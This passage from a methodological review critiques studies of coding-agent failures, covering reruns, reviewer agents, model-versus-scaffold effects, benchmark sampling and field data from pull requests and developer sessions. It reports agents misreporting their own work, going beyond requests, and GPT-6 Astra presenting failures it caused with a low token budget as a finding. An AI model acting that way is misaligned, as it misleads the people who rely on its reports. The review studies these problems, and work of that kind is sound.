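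Researchers can also measure the rate of false alarms directly by comparing agents with themselves. Badertdinov and Golubev did this and found a rate of 30.5%, slightly higher than the 26% expected from six independent tests at the 5% level.

### Thoughts that don't match actions

Bouzenia and Pradel read all 2,822 iterations of their 120 runs and labelled how each thought, action and result related to the next. They were particularly interested in mismatches, where the agent does something other than what it just wrote it would do. In one RepairAgent run, on a bug called Compress_13, the agent found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but then submitted an empty one. This confused the agent and prolonged the run from iteration 6 to iteration 38.

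Only 1 of RepairAgent's 10 successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of its 30 failed runs. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in eight. The failed runs were also nearly twice as long, so they had more chances to contain a mismatch. If 1.4% of iterations contained a mismatch, the rate in the failed runs, 43% of 40-iteration runs would have at least one, compared with 27% of 22-iteration runs. Length alone could account for about half of the gap.

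It is better to compare the rate per iteration.

| Agent | Mismatches in successful runs | Mismatches in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 4.8% |

The pattern is more convincing because all three agents show it. The zero for AutoCodeRover isn't very informative, because its successful runs contain only about 60 iterations in total.

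Failed runs also contained more repetition. RepairAgent repeated its previous action 11.3% of the time in failed runs and 5.3% in successful ones. But an agent whose first fix works has no reason to try again, so repetition could result from a hard task rather than cause the failure. Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, although they write that even one mismatch can cause failure.

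### Trajectories as graphs and sequences

Labelling runs by hand is feasible for 120 runs but not for thousands. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) automatically converted 4,000 runs into graphs. The runs came from SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four models. Each distinct action is a node, and arrows connect the actions in the order the agent took them, so repeating an earlier action creates a loop. Other arrows show how the agent moved between folders, files and blocks of code.

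The method also reduces each run to a string of letters: L for locating the problem, P for patching and V for validating. On the task django-10973, SWE-agent with Devstral produced L₅P₅LPV. It spent five steps locating the problem and five patching it, then went back for another look, made another edit and ran a test. With DeepSeek-V3, the string was just L₆P, because the agent made a single edit and never tested it. Both runs passed. (This is the task on which Yu and colleagues found 25 defective patches that the original tests accepted, so passing it without any validation isn't very reassuring.)

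The failed runs had larger graphs with more loops. But stronger models and harder tasks also produced larger graphs, so graph size, like run length, is an ambiguous sign of failure.

Loops are also ambiguous because their meaning can depend on whether the last edit worked. An agent that goes back to reading code may have misunderstood the problem if the edit failed, or may be looking for tests to run if it succeeded. Unlike a simple step count, the method separates these cases by checking the result of the edit.

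The letters still depend on simple rules. A test run before the first edit counts as locating the problem, and any test run after that counts as validation. An agent that edits immediately and then runs tests to work out what is wrong will therefore seem to spend a lot of time on validation.

### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model matters much more than the scaffold. Changing the model shifted SWE-agent's resolve rate by up to 51.5 percentage points and OpenHands' by up to 31.5. The gaps between scaffolds were smaller and shrank with newer models, from 19.4 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5.

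Zhao and colleagues ran seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench and concluded that both the model and the scaffold affect performance. Pass rates for the 21 combinations ranged from 19% to 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of its runs in MiniSWE, 30% in OpenHands and 40% in Terminus2, while Kimi K2 stayed between 31% and 33%. Average pass rates ranged from 30% to 38% across scaffolds and from 30% to 39% across models. Each combination's pass rate comes from at most 89 tasks and has a margin of error of about ten points, so small gaps may be noise, but Gemini's 21-point gap between MiniSWE and Terminus2 probably isn't.

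The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Mehtiyev and Assunção's models range from Claude 3 Opus, which solved 15% of the tasks, to Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 79%. With such a wide range, the model is bound to look important. Zhao and colleagues' models are much closer in strength, so the scaffold can account for more of the difference in results. The relative importance of the model and scaffold therefore depends on which models and scaffolds a study includes.

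The size of the gap also depends on which scaffolds are compared. The 3.8-point gap for Claude 4 Sonnet is between SWE-agent and OpenHands. Mehtiyev and Assunção's results also include an agent from EPAM that solved 76.8% of the tasks with the same model, and including it widens the gap to 10.2 points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* covers eight scaffolds with this model on the same leaderboard, and the gap between the best and worst is 19.8 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with nine scaffolds, it is 29.8 points. The gap seems to shrink with the newer model, but it remains large. The 0.9-point gap for Opus 4.5 comes from only two scaffolds, both good.

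Leaderboard data can exaggerate the effect of scaffolds, because teams keep changing them. EPAM's three submissions of its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Teams may also tune a scaffold for one model.

The best scaffold can differ from model to model. The ranking of Agentless and EPAM's scaffold reverses when the model changes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. In Zhao and colleagues' study, GPT-5 did best with OpenHands and Gemini did best with Terminus2. Averaging each scaffold's effect across models would hide these differences.

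Dan and colleagues ran the same models in the same scaffolds under one protocol, so their results are easier to interpret.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold made little difference to the two stronger models, but for Inkling, switching from OpenCode to Pi nearly doubled the share of failed tasks, from 8.4% to 15.9%. The two conclusions may therefore be compatible. A strong model may do well in almost any reasonable scaffold when the tasks are easy for it, while the scaffold matters more for a weaker model or harder tasks. Three models are too few to prove this, especially since scores near 100% leave little room for a difference between scaffolds.

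As a second argument for the importance of the model, Mehtiyev and Assunção report that agents with the same model had the same outcome on 71% to 93% of tasks, while agents with the same scaffold but different models did so on only 47% to 88%. But two agents with very different resolve rates have to disagree on many tasks. Within SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6%, so they can agree on at most 48.5%. The 47% at the bottom of the range mostly reflects the difference in their resolve rates. A fairer test would compare pairs of agents with similar resolve rates.

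A small average effect can also hide a bad design choice. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds, which gave the model 0 to 37 tools and used control strategies ranging from fixed sequences of steps to tree search. To learn which choices matter, researchers would have to keep the model fixed and change one part of the scaffold at a time. Rombaut criticises earlier trajectory studies, including those by Majgaonkar and colleagues and Bouzenia and Pradel, for using different models in different agents. This makes it hard to attribute differences between the agents to their scaffolds, but it doesn't affect comparisons between one agent's successful and failed runs.

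The task affects the outcome of an individual run far more than the model or the scaffold does. In Dan and colleagues' data, the task accounts for 31.7% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. Most of the remaining 65% comes from luck and from particular agents doing well or badly on particular tasks, and a single attempt at each task can't separate the two. The scaffold can still matter to users because it can affect the cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with pass rates only 1.5 points apart.

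## Testing whether a suspected cause is the real one

Liu and colleagues attribute about 65% of the failures they studied to flawed reasoning. That attribution is a hypothesis, because annotators inferred the cause from reading what the agent did. To test it, a researcher has to change the suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent now succeeds.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. The paper describes an experiment, *ChainSWE*, that comes close to a clean test. Agents tried to fix a series of bugs in one repository. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier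 changes. The bugs were the same in both cases, so the inherited code is a convincing explanation for the difference.

"Flawed reasoning" is harder to test because a researcher can't directly remove it. The researcher first has to restate it as a more specific failure, such as "the agent doesn't notice that its test still fails", and could then test that explanation by changing the scaffold to show the test result more clearly.

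Keeping everything else the same can also be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored it, with a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies always agreed with each other. But when the simulated tools failed at random 20% of the time, the copies diverged from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases, because the saved state left out the position in the random number sequence. Anyone who had edited a restored run and compared it with the original would have blamed the edit for the difference. It is safer to compare the edited run with an unedited restored run.

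### Failed tasks do better the second time

Sometimes an agent fails a task because it was unlucky. If a researcher reruns the failed tasks, some will pass even though nothing has changed. This is called *regression to the mean*. A group selected for an extreme result tends to score closer to its usual average the next time.

Rerunning a failed task produces a pass often enough to matter. Jiang and colleagues' repeated runs imply that after a failed run, another run of the same model on the same task passed 9% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, 15% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When *AgentLens* ran 32 test scenarios five times each, only one failed every time. The rate was lower in a dataset cited by Canale and Soulis, where unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures.

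*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it would be to rerun only the failures. It compares four models' public results on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with new runs that had different instructions about writing tests.

| Model | Earlier failures that now passed | Earlier successes that now failed | Net change |
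|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 of 141 (19%) | 27 of 359 (8%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17 of 129 (13%) | 22 of 371 (6%) | −5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43 of 183 (23%) | 56 of 317 (18%) | −13 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 48 of 200 (24%) | 57 of 300 (19%) | −9 |

With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 19% of the tasks it had previously failed, but over all 500 tasks, these gains were cancelled out by failures on tasks it had previously solved. Someone who reran only the original failures would have missed the new ones and could have reported that the prompt fixed 19% of failures.

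### A second agent that reviews the first

Liu and colleagues added a second agent to OpenHands as a reviewer, with their list of failure modes in its prompt. The first agent has to consult the reviewer at set points, such as before it writes a fix, and the reviewer also steps in when the session seems to be going wrong. Both agents run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they solved 24 of 108 issues (22%) that OpenHands had failed to solve alone.

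The paper calls these issues "previously intractable", but its evidence is one failed run per issue, taken from public leaderboard logs. If a plain rerun had a 15% chance of solving each issue, reruns would solve about 16 without a reviewer, and the probability of solving 24 or more would be about 3%. At a 20% chance, reruns would solve about 22, and the probability of solving 24 or more would be about a third. Both rates are within the range in the table above, so we can't tell whether the reviewer helped without knowing the success rate of plain reruns on these issues, which the paper doesn't report.

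The paper reports that OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, working alone, solved only 7 of the 108. But this comparison changes the model as well as removing the reviewer, so it can't replace a rerun with the same model.

The 7 is also much lower than expected from other results with that model, possibly because of a limit on run length. Liu and colleagues gave their two-agent system 40 rounds, while in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data the median run of OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet took 60 steps. If Liu and colleagues applied the same limit to the comparison, it may have cut many runs short.

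Another problem is that the taxonomy came partly from the same 108 failures, so its list of failure modes suits these issues better than it would suit new ones. The overlap is probably not a serious leak, because a general definition such as "evasive repair" can't reveal the fix for a particular bug.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the reviewer corrected the failure types it was meant to address, including six cases of misread test output and five of evasive repair. These types were already common, so plain reruns would probably fix many of these cases too. Showing that the reviewer targets these types would require it to have a higher success rate than plain reruns on each one.

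Their main example doesn't fit the "flawed reasoning" diagnosis very well either. In django-11239, the first agent planned to pass security settings to a PostgreSQL program as command-line arguments, and the reviewing agent replied that the program reads them from environment variables. Missing that fact would normally count as a gap in knowledge under Liu and colleagues' own scheme. Since both agents used the same model, the first could presumably have produced the fact too if something had prompted it to check.

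A reviewer may help for a reason unrelated to the taxonomy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues on mathematics and logic problems. Models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it appeared to come from somewhere other than their own thoughts, even though the wording was identical. If coding agents behave the same way, a reviewer without the taxonomy might help just as much.

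Four conditions would separate these explanations:

| Condition | What changes |
|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing: OpenHands tries again alone |
| Plain reviewer | A second agent reviews the work, without a list of failure modes |
| Placebo reviewer | The second agent gets an equally long list of failure modes from an unrelated kind of work |
| Taxonomy reviewer | The second agent gets Liu and colleagues' list |

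All four conditions need the same model and the same limits on rounds and tokens. The gap between the plain reviewer and the rerun measures the benefit of having a reviewer. The gap between the taxonomy and the placebo measures the benefit of the list's content rather than its length or authoritative tone. But an irrelevant list might distract the reviewer, so the taxonomy should also beat the plain reviewer.

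Reliably detecting a rise from 15% to 22% would require about 460 issues in each condition, with one attempt per issue. Five attempts at each of the 108 issues would give similar precision, but only for claims about those issues.

### Hints that may contain the answer

Filippelli and colleagues tried a simpler use of their taxonomy of failed bug-reproducing tests. They took 11 issues for which AssertFlip, running on GPT-5-mini, had produced a bad test. They added a sentence of advice to each issue, written for that test's type of failure, and ran the tool again. Seven of the 11 new tests were valid.

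| Type of failure | What the added advice named | New tests that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong use of a library | The library or classes to understand | 2 of 6 |
| Wrong input or mock | The object to imitate | 2 of 2 |
| Wrong assertion | What the assertion should reflect | 3 of 3 |

They report no rerun without the advice. Luck is a less likely explanation here than in the reviewer experiment, because if a rerun had a 15% chance of solving each issue, it would solve seven or more about once in 3,000 times. But at a 40% chance, that would happen about once in ten times, and nobody has published the rerun success rate for this tool on these issues.

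The bigger concern is that the advice pointed to the specific thing the previous test had missed, which goes well beyond a general reminder to check assertions carefully. Each sentence of advice came from a template with a blank, which the researchers filled in after seeing what had gone wrong. In astropy-14309, the failed test had checked only for an empty list, and the added sentence told the tool to make its assertions reflect "all possible file formats that .ecsv should return". In sphinx-10466, the advice was to treat the Catalog class as "the sole source of truth".

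The advice worked in all five cases where it described what to imitate or check, but in only two of the six where it mostly named a library. Leaked answers would produce this pattern. Filippelli and colleagues instead argue that using a library correctly takes more context than one sentence can supply. Eleven issues are too few to tell which explanation is right.

A fairer test would have someone fill in the blanks from the issue and the original code, without seeing the failed test or the developers' test. It would also pair some issues with advice meant for a different type of failure. If the taxonomy is responsible for the improvement, the matching advice should help more than the mismatched advice. Canale and Soulis took stricter precautions in their replay experiments. The diagnosing model could replace only one action, and the researchers deleted any free text in it so that the model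 could not pass along a plan.

### Does it help when agents write their own tests?

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that spend more of a run on validation tend to solve more tasks, with a correlation of +0.50 across 19 agents. Chen and colleagues changed one form of validation directly by telling agents either to write new test files or not to.

They first looked at six models in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with its normal prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them in only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Across the six models, the rank correlation between writing test files and solving tasks comes to about −0.6. Six models are far too few to show that writing tests does harm, but the change of sign illustrates how much such a correlation depends on which agents are chosen and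 how testing is measured.

They asked two models that often wrote no test files to write at least one per task, and they asked two models that nearly always wrote test files not to write any. In the table, "changed as asked" is the share of tasks on which the model followed the request and had done the opposite before.

| Model | Instruction | Changed as asked | Tasks solved | Input tokens | Output tokens |
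|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant, but writing tests could still have a useful benefit. Kimi's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Together, the two models that stopped writing tests show a loss of 2.2 points, with an interval from about −5.0 to +0.6. New test files probably help these models a little but add a lot of cost. For GPT-5.2, they added cost without a visible benefit.

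Comparing results over all 500 tasks avoids the selection bias that comes from counting only the tasks where the model followed the instruction. DeepSeek solved 21 fewer of the 373 tasks on which it stopped writing tests, and 12 more of the other 127. The researchers did not control which tasks fell into each group, and the model may have complied more often on certain kinds of tasks.

The experiment gives better evidence about cause than the correlation does, because it compares each model with itself on the same tasks. But it covers a narrower behaviour, since agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out code directly in the terminal. The results therefore don't contradict Dan and colleagues' finding that runs with a test after the last edit succeed more often. The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because each condition had one run per task and some of the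 public results came from older versions of the scaffold or a different model provider. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the prompts alone.

### Building new tasks around a suspected trigger

All of these experiments rerun old tasks. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, build new ones to find out whether an agent repeats the same mistake in a different setting. Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but stops before saving the report. The method works like this:

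1. A language model builds a new task from a benchmark task that the agent failed. The reference solution has to pass and doing nothing has to fail. A separate reviewing session checks for unfair requirements and shortcuts.
2. The agent attempts the task. If it fails, a model writes an explanation that names the mistake, the point where it happened, the condition that triggered it and the action that would have corrected it.
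3. The builder creates "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the surroundings. The spreadsheet might become a database query that also has to end with a saved file.
4. The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times. A model judges whether the same mistake recurred, and one recurrence is enough for the sibling to count.
5. With at least three siblings, the mistake counts as the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in two thirds or more of them, and as specific to the original task if it recurs in none.

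Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations this way, but 25 had too few siblings to judge. Of the other 94, 48 recurred in no sibling, 26 recurred in some, and only 20 met the standard for general behaviour. About half of these 94 therefore failed to predict the agent's behaviour on even one new task, which is a good reason to distrust explanations based on a single trajectory.

However, a recurring mistake doesn't show that the trigger caused it. The paper doesn't describe any matching tasks with the trigger removed. Suppose an agent forgets to save its output in 30% of runs, whatever the task. The mistake would appear in at least one of three attempts at a sibling 66% of the time, and in at least two of three siblings 73% of the time. The explanation would usually pass, even if the trigger it named was irrelevant. The test can also miss a real but rare mistake. One that occurs in 10%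 of runs has a 39% chance of not appearing in any of nine attempts.

Removing the suspected trigger must leave the mistake possible. If the supposed trigger is "the task requires a saved file", a task without that requirement can't produce the mistake, so the comparison can't test the explanation. The explanation has to name something that could vary while a file is still required, such as a long calculation before the save.

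GPT-5.6 Sol built the tasks, reviewed them, explained the failures and judged the recurrences, so one misunderstanding could affect every step. Two people checked a sample of the final failure descriptions, but not the recurrence verdicts. The results also provide little evidence about program repair. Huang and colleagues tried 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro as starting points but could use none of them, because the agent solved six and the other six couldn't be built.

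### A design that researchers could use

An agent might submit bad patches because it misreads test output. To test this hypothesis, a scaffold could add a line after each test run stating how many tests failed. The placebo would be a line of about the same length with harmless information, such as how long the tests took.

1. **Write down the prediction first.** For example, the failure count will raise the success rate by at least seven percentage points over the placebo, and fewer runs will end with the agent claiming success while a test still fails. Also write down which result would count against the hypothesis.
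2. **Use fresh tasks.** None of them should have contributed to the taxonomy or to the wording of the added line. Check that their tests are fair.
3. **Select with one set of runs and measure with another.** Run the agent once and keep about 110 tasks that it failed, along with some that it solved, in case the change does harm. Leave these first runs out of the results.
4. **Run three conditions side by side.** Attempt every task five times with the unchanged agent, five with the placebo and five with the failure count, using the same versions of the model and scaffold throughout.
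5. **Check that the change took effect.** OpenHands' prompt is 16 times as long as SWE-agent's and prescribes a detailed workflow, yet Mehtiyev and Assunção found about the same amount of validation under both, 20.0 and 18.2 actions per run.
6. **Compare whole groups.** Include every run in its assigned condition, even if the agent ignored the added line.

The 110 failed tasks would need 1,650 runs. Chen and colleagues paid about $1,600 for 2,000 runs, so a small research group could afford this, at least with similar models. For larger studies that use all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues' figures suggest that two runs per condition are typically enough to detect a five-point difference.

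Setting the rules for a comparison in advance keeps researchers from treating a suggestive result as a finding. In a collection of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route, so the figure does not show that agents are weakest there. The researchers had decided before looking at any outcomes that they would not rank the routes unless at least three remained after grouping. Only two did, so they drew no conclusion about which was more dangerous.

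The prediction in the test-output experiment has two parts, fewer false claims of success and more solved tasks, because either could fail alone. If the agent makes fewer false claims but solves no more tasks, it was misreading the output, and correcting that wasn't enough to produce a working patch. If it solves more tasks but makes just as many false claims, the added line helped for some other reason, and the original explanation is probably wrong.

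## Generalising to other agents, other tasks and working projects

An experiment on one agent and one set of tasks does not show whether the result holds for next year's model or a company's private code. Yin distinguishes two ways to argue that it does: statistically, from a random sample, or analytically, from a case. For coding agents, analytic generalisation usually means identifying a mechanism and the conditions under which it should recur.

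Wieringa and Daneva (2015) make a similar distinction in *Six strategies for generalizing software engineering theories*. With sample-based strategies, researchers look for patterns in the aggregate that no single case would show. With case-based strategies, they generalise about the components of a case, assuming that components vary less than whole cases do.

Two GPT-5 runs from earlier sections illustrate the case-based approach: the scikit-learn repair with the ineffective `sed` command and the website built in the wrong directory. The runs otherwise have little in common, but in both, a command failed silently and the agent carried on as if it had worked. A researcher can predict that agents will make this mistake wherever tools fail silently, and less often where tools report the problem. Others can test this prediction, but it includes no estimate of how often agents will make the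 mistake. The mistake may also be specific to GPT-5, since both runs used that model.

Wieringa and Daneva also distinguish between generalising from one laboratory setting to another and generalising from the laboratory to the field. A benchmark is a laboratory in this sense. They argue that a theory is useful if it explains enough about a large enough class of cases, even if it isn't universal.

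Stol and Fitzgerald explain in *Guidelines for Conducting Software Engineering Research* that no single study design can maximise coverage of many actors, precise control and realism all at once. A replay experiment offers control, while Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 19 agents covers many actors. Researchers who want realism have to observe agents in use.

### What 500 tasks can represent

SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from SWE-bench, which includes only changes to popular Python packages that resolved a reported issue and added or changed tests. It is therefore not a random sample of software work. It excludes work in other languages, work without tests, and work that began with a conversation instead of an issue, and no margin of error can correct for these exclusions.

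The 500 tasks aren't 500 independent observations either. Django supplies 231 of them, SymPy 75 and Flask only one. Tasks from one project share code, conventions and test tools, so an agent that copes badly with Django's test runner may fail many tasks for the same reason. The usual way to allow for this is to calculate an effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

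Here *n* is the number of tasks, and *m* is the average number of tasks per project, weighted towards projects with more tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, *m* is about 129. The correlation ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a project, from 0 (no more similar than outcomes from different projects) to 1 (identical).

If ρ were only 0.05, the 500 tasks would provide as much information about other projects as roughly 67 independent tasks, and the margin of error would grow from 4.4 to 12 percentage points. If ρ were 1, they would provide as much as fewer than four independent tasks. Even these figures assume that the 12 projects are a random sample, which they are not.

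The same imbalance affects failure percentages. Suppose a failure mode causes 30% of the failures in Django and 10% in every other project, and each project's share of the failures matches its share of the tasks. The mode then causes 19% of all failures on the benchmark. If each project counts equally, the figure is 12%. Both figures are correct, and a study that reports results by project lets readers use whichever they need.

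Private code is harder to get, so benchmarks of it tend to be small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from codebases that the company licensed from businesses. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, came first with 38.8%, less than half of what Claude Fable 5 scored on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark has 640 runs across eight combinations of model and scaffold, so each combination probably attempted each task eight times. The top score would then be 31 passes out of 80. If the agent usually gets the same result each time it attempts a given task, the margin of error is close to 30 points. The result shows that some business tasks are still hard for a leading agent, but it is a poor estimate of the proportion that are.

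### Sessions with real developers

In a benchmark, there is no developer to object to what the agent is doing. Tang and colleagues looked for developers' objections in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most of the sessions (14,789) are chat histories that developers saved to public GitHub repositories with a tool called SpecStory between September 2024 and April 2026. The rest come from developers who agreed to public logging through another tool, Entire.io, in early 2026.

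GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible episodes of pushback. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half because the conversations didn't support them, leaving the 16,118 episodes discussed earlier. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

| What went wrong | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% | 32% | 49% |
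| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Botched a command or tool call | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Faulty code, the problem benchmarks are designed to catch, comes fourth. Hidden tests would miss many of the other problems. In one episode, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent produced a full migration workflow, which could easily pass a test.

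However, the ranking reflects what developers complained about in the chat. They will probably say so when the agent ignores their instructions, but they may fix a small bug by hand, which leaves no episode. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes faulty code look rarer than it is. The developers in their study also chose to make their sessions public, so early adopters are probably overrepresented and private company work is mostly missing.

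Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, while broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of the episodes. Command-line sessions also became more common, and they have fewer episodes per message than editor sessions (0.051 compared with 0.132). The fitted trend implies a drop of about 0.12 episodes per message. A complete switch from editors to the command line would by itself produce a drop of about 0.08, so the change in the mix of sessions could explain a large part of the improvement.

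When Tang and colleagues analysed each setting separately, the share of broken constraints rose significantly in both. The share of misreported work did not rise significantly in either, so its overall growth may only reflect the move to the command line, where misreported work is more common.

### Pull requests in public projects

A *pull request* is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers merged 71.5% of them. OpenAI's Codex opened almost two thirds of the requests and had 82.6% of its own merged, compared with 51% for the other four agents combined. Documentation changes were merged most often, at 84%, compared with 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

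The researchers then drew 600 unmerged pull requests, balanced across the agents, and gave each one a primary reason for rejection. They could no longer open 38 of them.

| Reason | Pull requests | Share of the 562 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without meaningful human review | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicated other work | 142 | 25% |
| Failed the project's automated checks | 99 | 18% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
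| Anything else | 59 | 10% |

(The paper divides by 600, which makes the first share 38%. Its summary says that a majority failed for lack of review, but neither figure is a majority.)

The 6% doesn't measure how often agents write bad code, because nobody reviewed the code in the largest group. The balanced sample also gives extra weight to rarely used agents. Claude Code had only 188 unmerged requests while Codex had 3,795, so the shares would have to be reweighted to describe unmerged requests in general. The labelling is also weak because only one person labelled each of the last 500.

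*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) sorts 326 rejected bug fixes by 12 reasons for rejection. The fixes came from a pool of 8,106 pull requests, the same as the number of bug fixes in Ehsani and colleagues' breakdown by task, so the two studies almost certainly used the same pull requests. Agreement between their conclusions would be reassuring about the labelling, but it wouldn't be a replication on new data.

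Merge rates also depend on who decides whether to merge. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 attempts by six agents to make software faster or less wasteful. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person running them, and that person did the merging in 81% to 95% of merged cases, depending on the agent. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so somebody else has to approve their work. Self-merging probably explains a good part of Codex's lead in merge rate.

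People who merged their own agent's work did so within an hour in 209 of 306 cases, and 97% of those fast merges have no human comment. In one case, the owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js took four minutes to merge a Codex fix that was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recalculate it. The new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so the program still recalculates the data for decoded audio every time.

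Rejections can be just as uninformative, as Qi and colleagues found no stated reason in 61% of them. Devin closed 37 of its own pull requests after inactivity, 26 of them without any human comment. The acceptance rate also rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's record of merged work in the same repository, while the coded content of the fix made no detectable difference.

To find out whether merged fixes work, the researchers rebuilt 30 of them and measured the code before and after each change, using three workload sizes and 12 repetitions per version. A fix met their *delivery criterion* if, on the largest workload, it cut median resource use by at least 5%, the difference was statistically clear, and the result was consistent with any figure the agent had claimed.

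Eighteen of the 30 met the criterion. Three made the code faster but fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the existing tests didn't cover, though some of those changes may be harmless.

The 60% success rate would have a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 75% if the 30 cases were a random sample, but they weren't. Qi and colleagues chose them from the 216 merged fixes that changed a test, and needed code that could run without a network, graphics processor, user interface or database. Fixes that come with tests may be better than average, but leaving out databases removes cases where one fewer query could save a lot of time, so it isn't clear whether the selection raised or lowered the success rate. The 30 cases do show that maintainers sometimes merge performance fixes that don't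 improve performance.

The researchers also tested 23 rejected fixes, and only six delivered at least half of the improvement that the agent had claimed. They decline to compare these fixes with the accepted ones because they ran the rejected fixes only three times per version, mostly on workloads that an AI agent had built, and used a different rule for success. The results therefore don't establish that maintainers reject the right fixes.

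### Benchmark scores and hand-graded work

Epoch AI has also tried to get closer to real work by giving models its own staff's tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A model's score is the share of the criteria for human work that its output meets. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that an output scoring 65%, the average for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, still counts as a failed task because a manager would send it back.

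In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which should worry anyone who uses agents to analyse failures.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a round with newer models, and again none of the six met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

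An index can hide differences like this because it combines many benchmarks into one number. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but scored lower on software engineering. Index scores can also change after publication, and Fable 5.1's had risen to 166 by late October.

The 17-point gap is not very precise either. If the November round had about as many tasks as the October one, the gap amounts to less than two tasks' worth of criteria. Most of the tasks also have little to do with repairing programs, and hand grading depends on what Epoch's staff consider good work. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that agents with equal benchmark scores are equally useful, but it is much weaker evidence about which of the two would do better at another company.

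### How findings age

The field data already describe older agents. The pull requests in *Merged, Not Measured* date from October 2025 or earlier, and Tang and colleagues' sessions end in April 2026.

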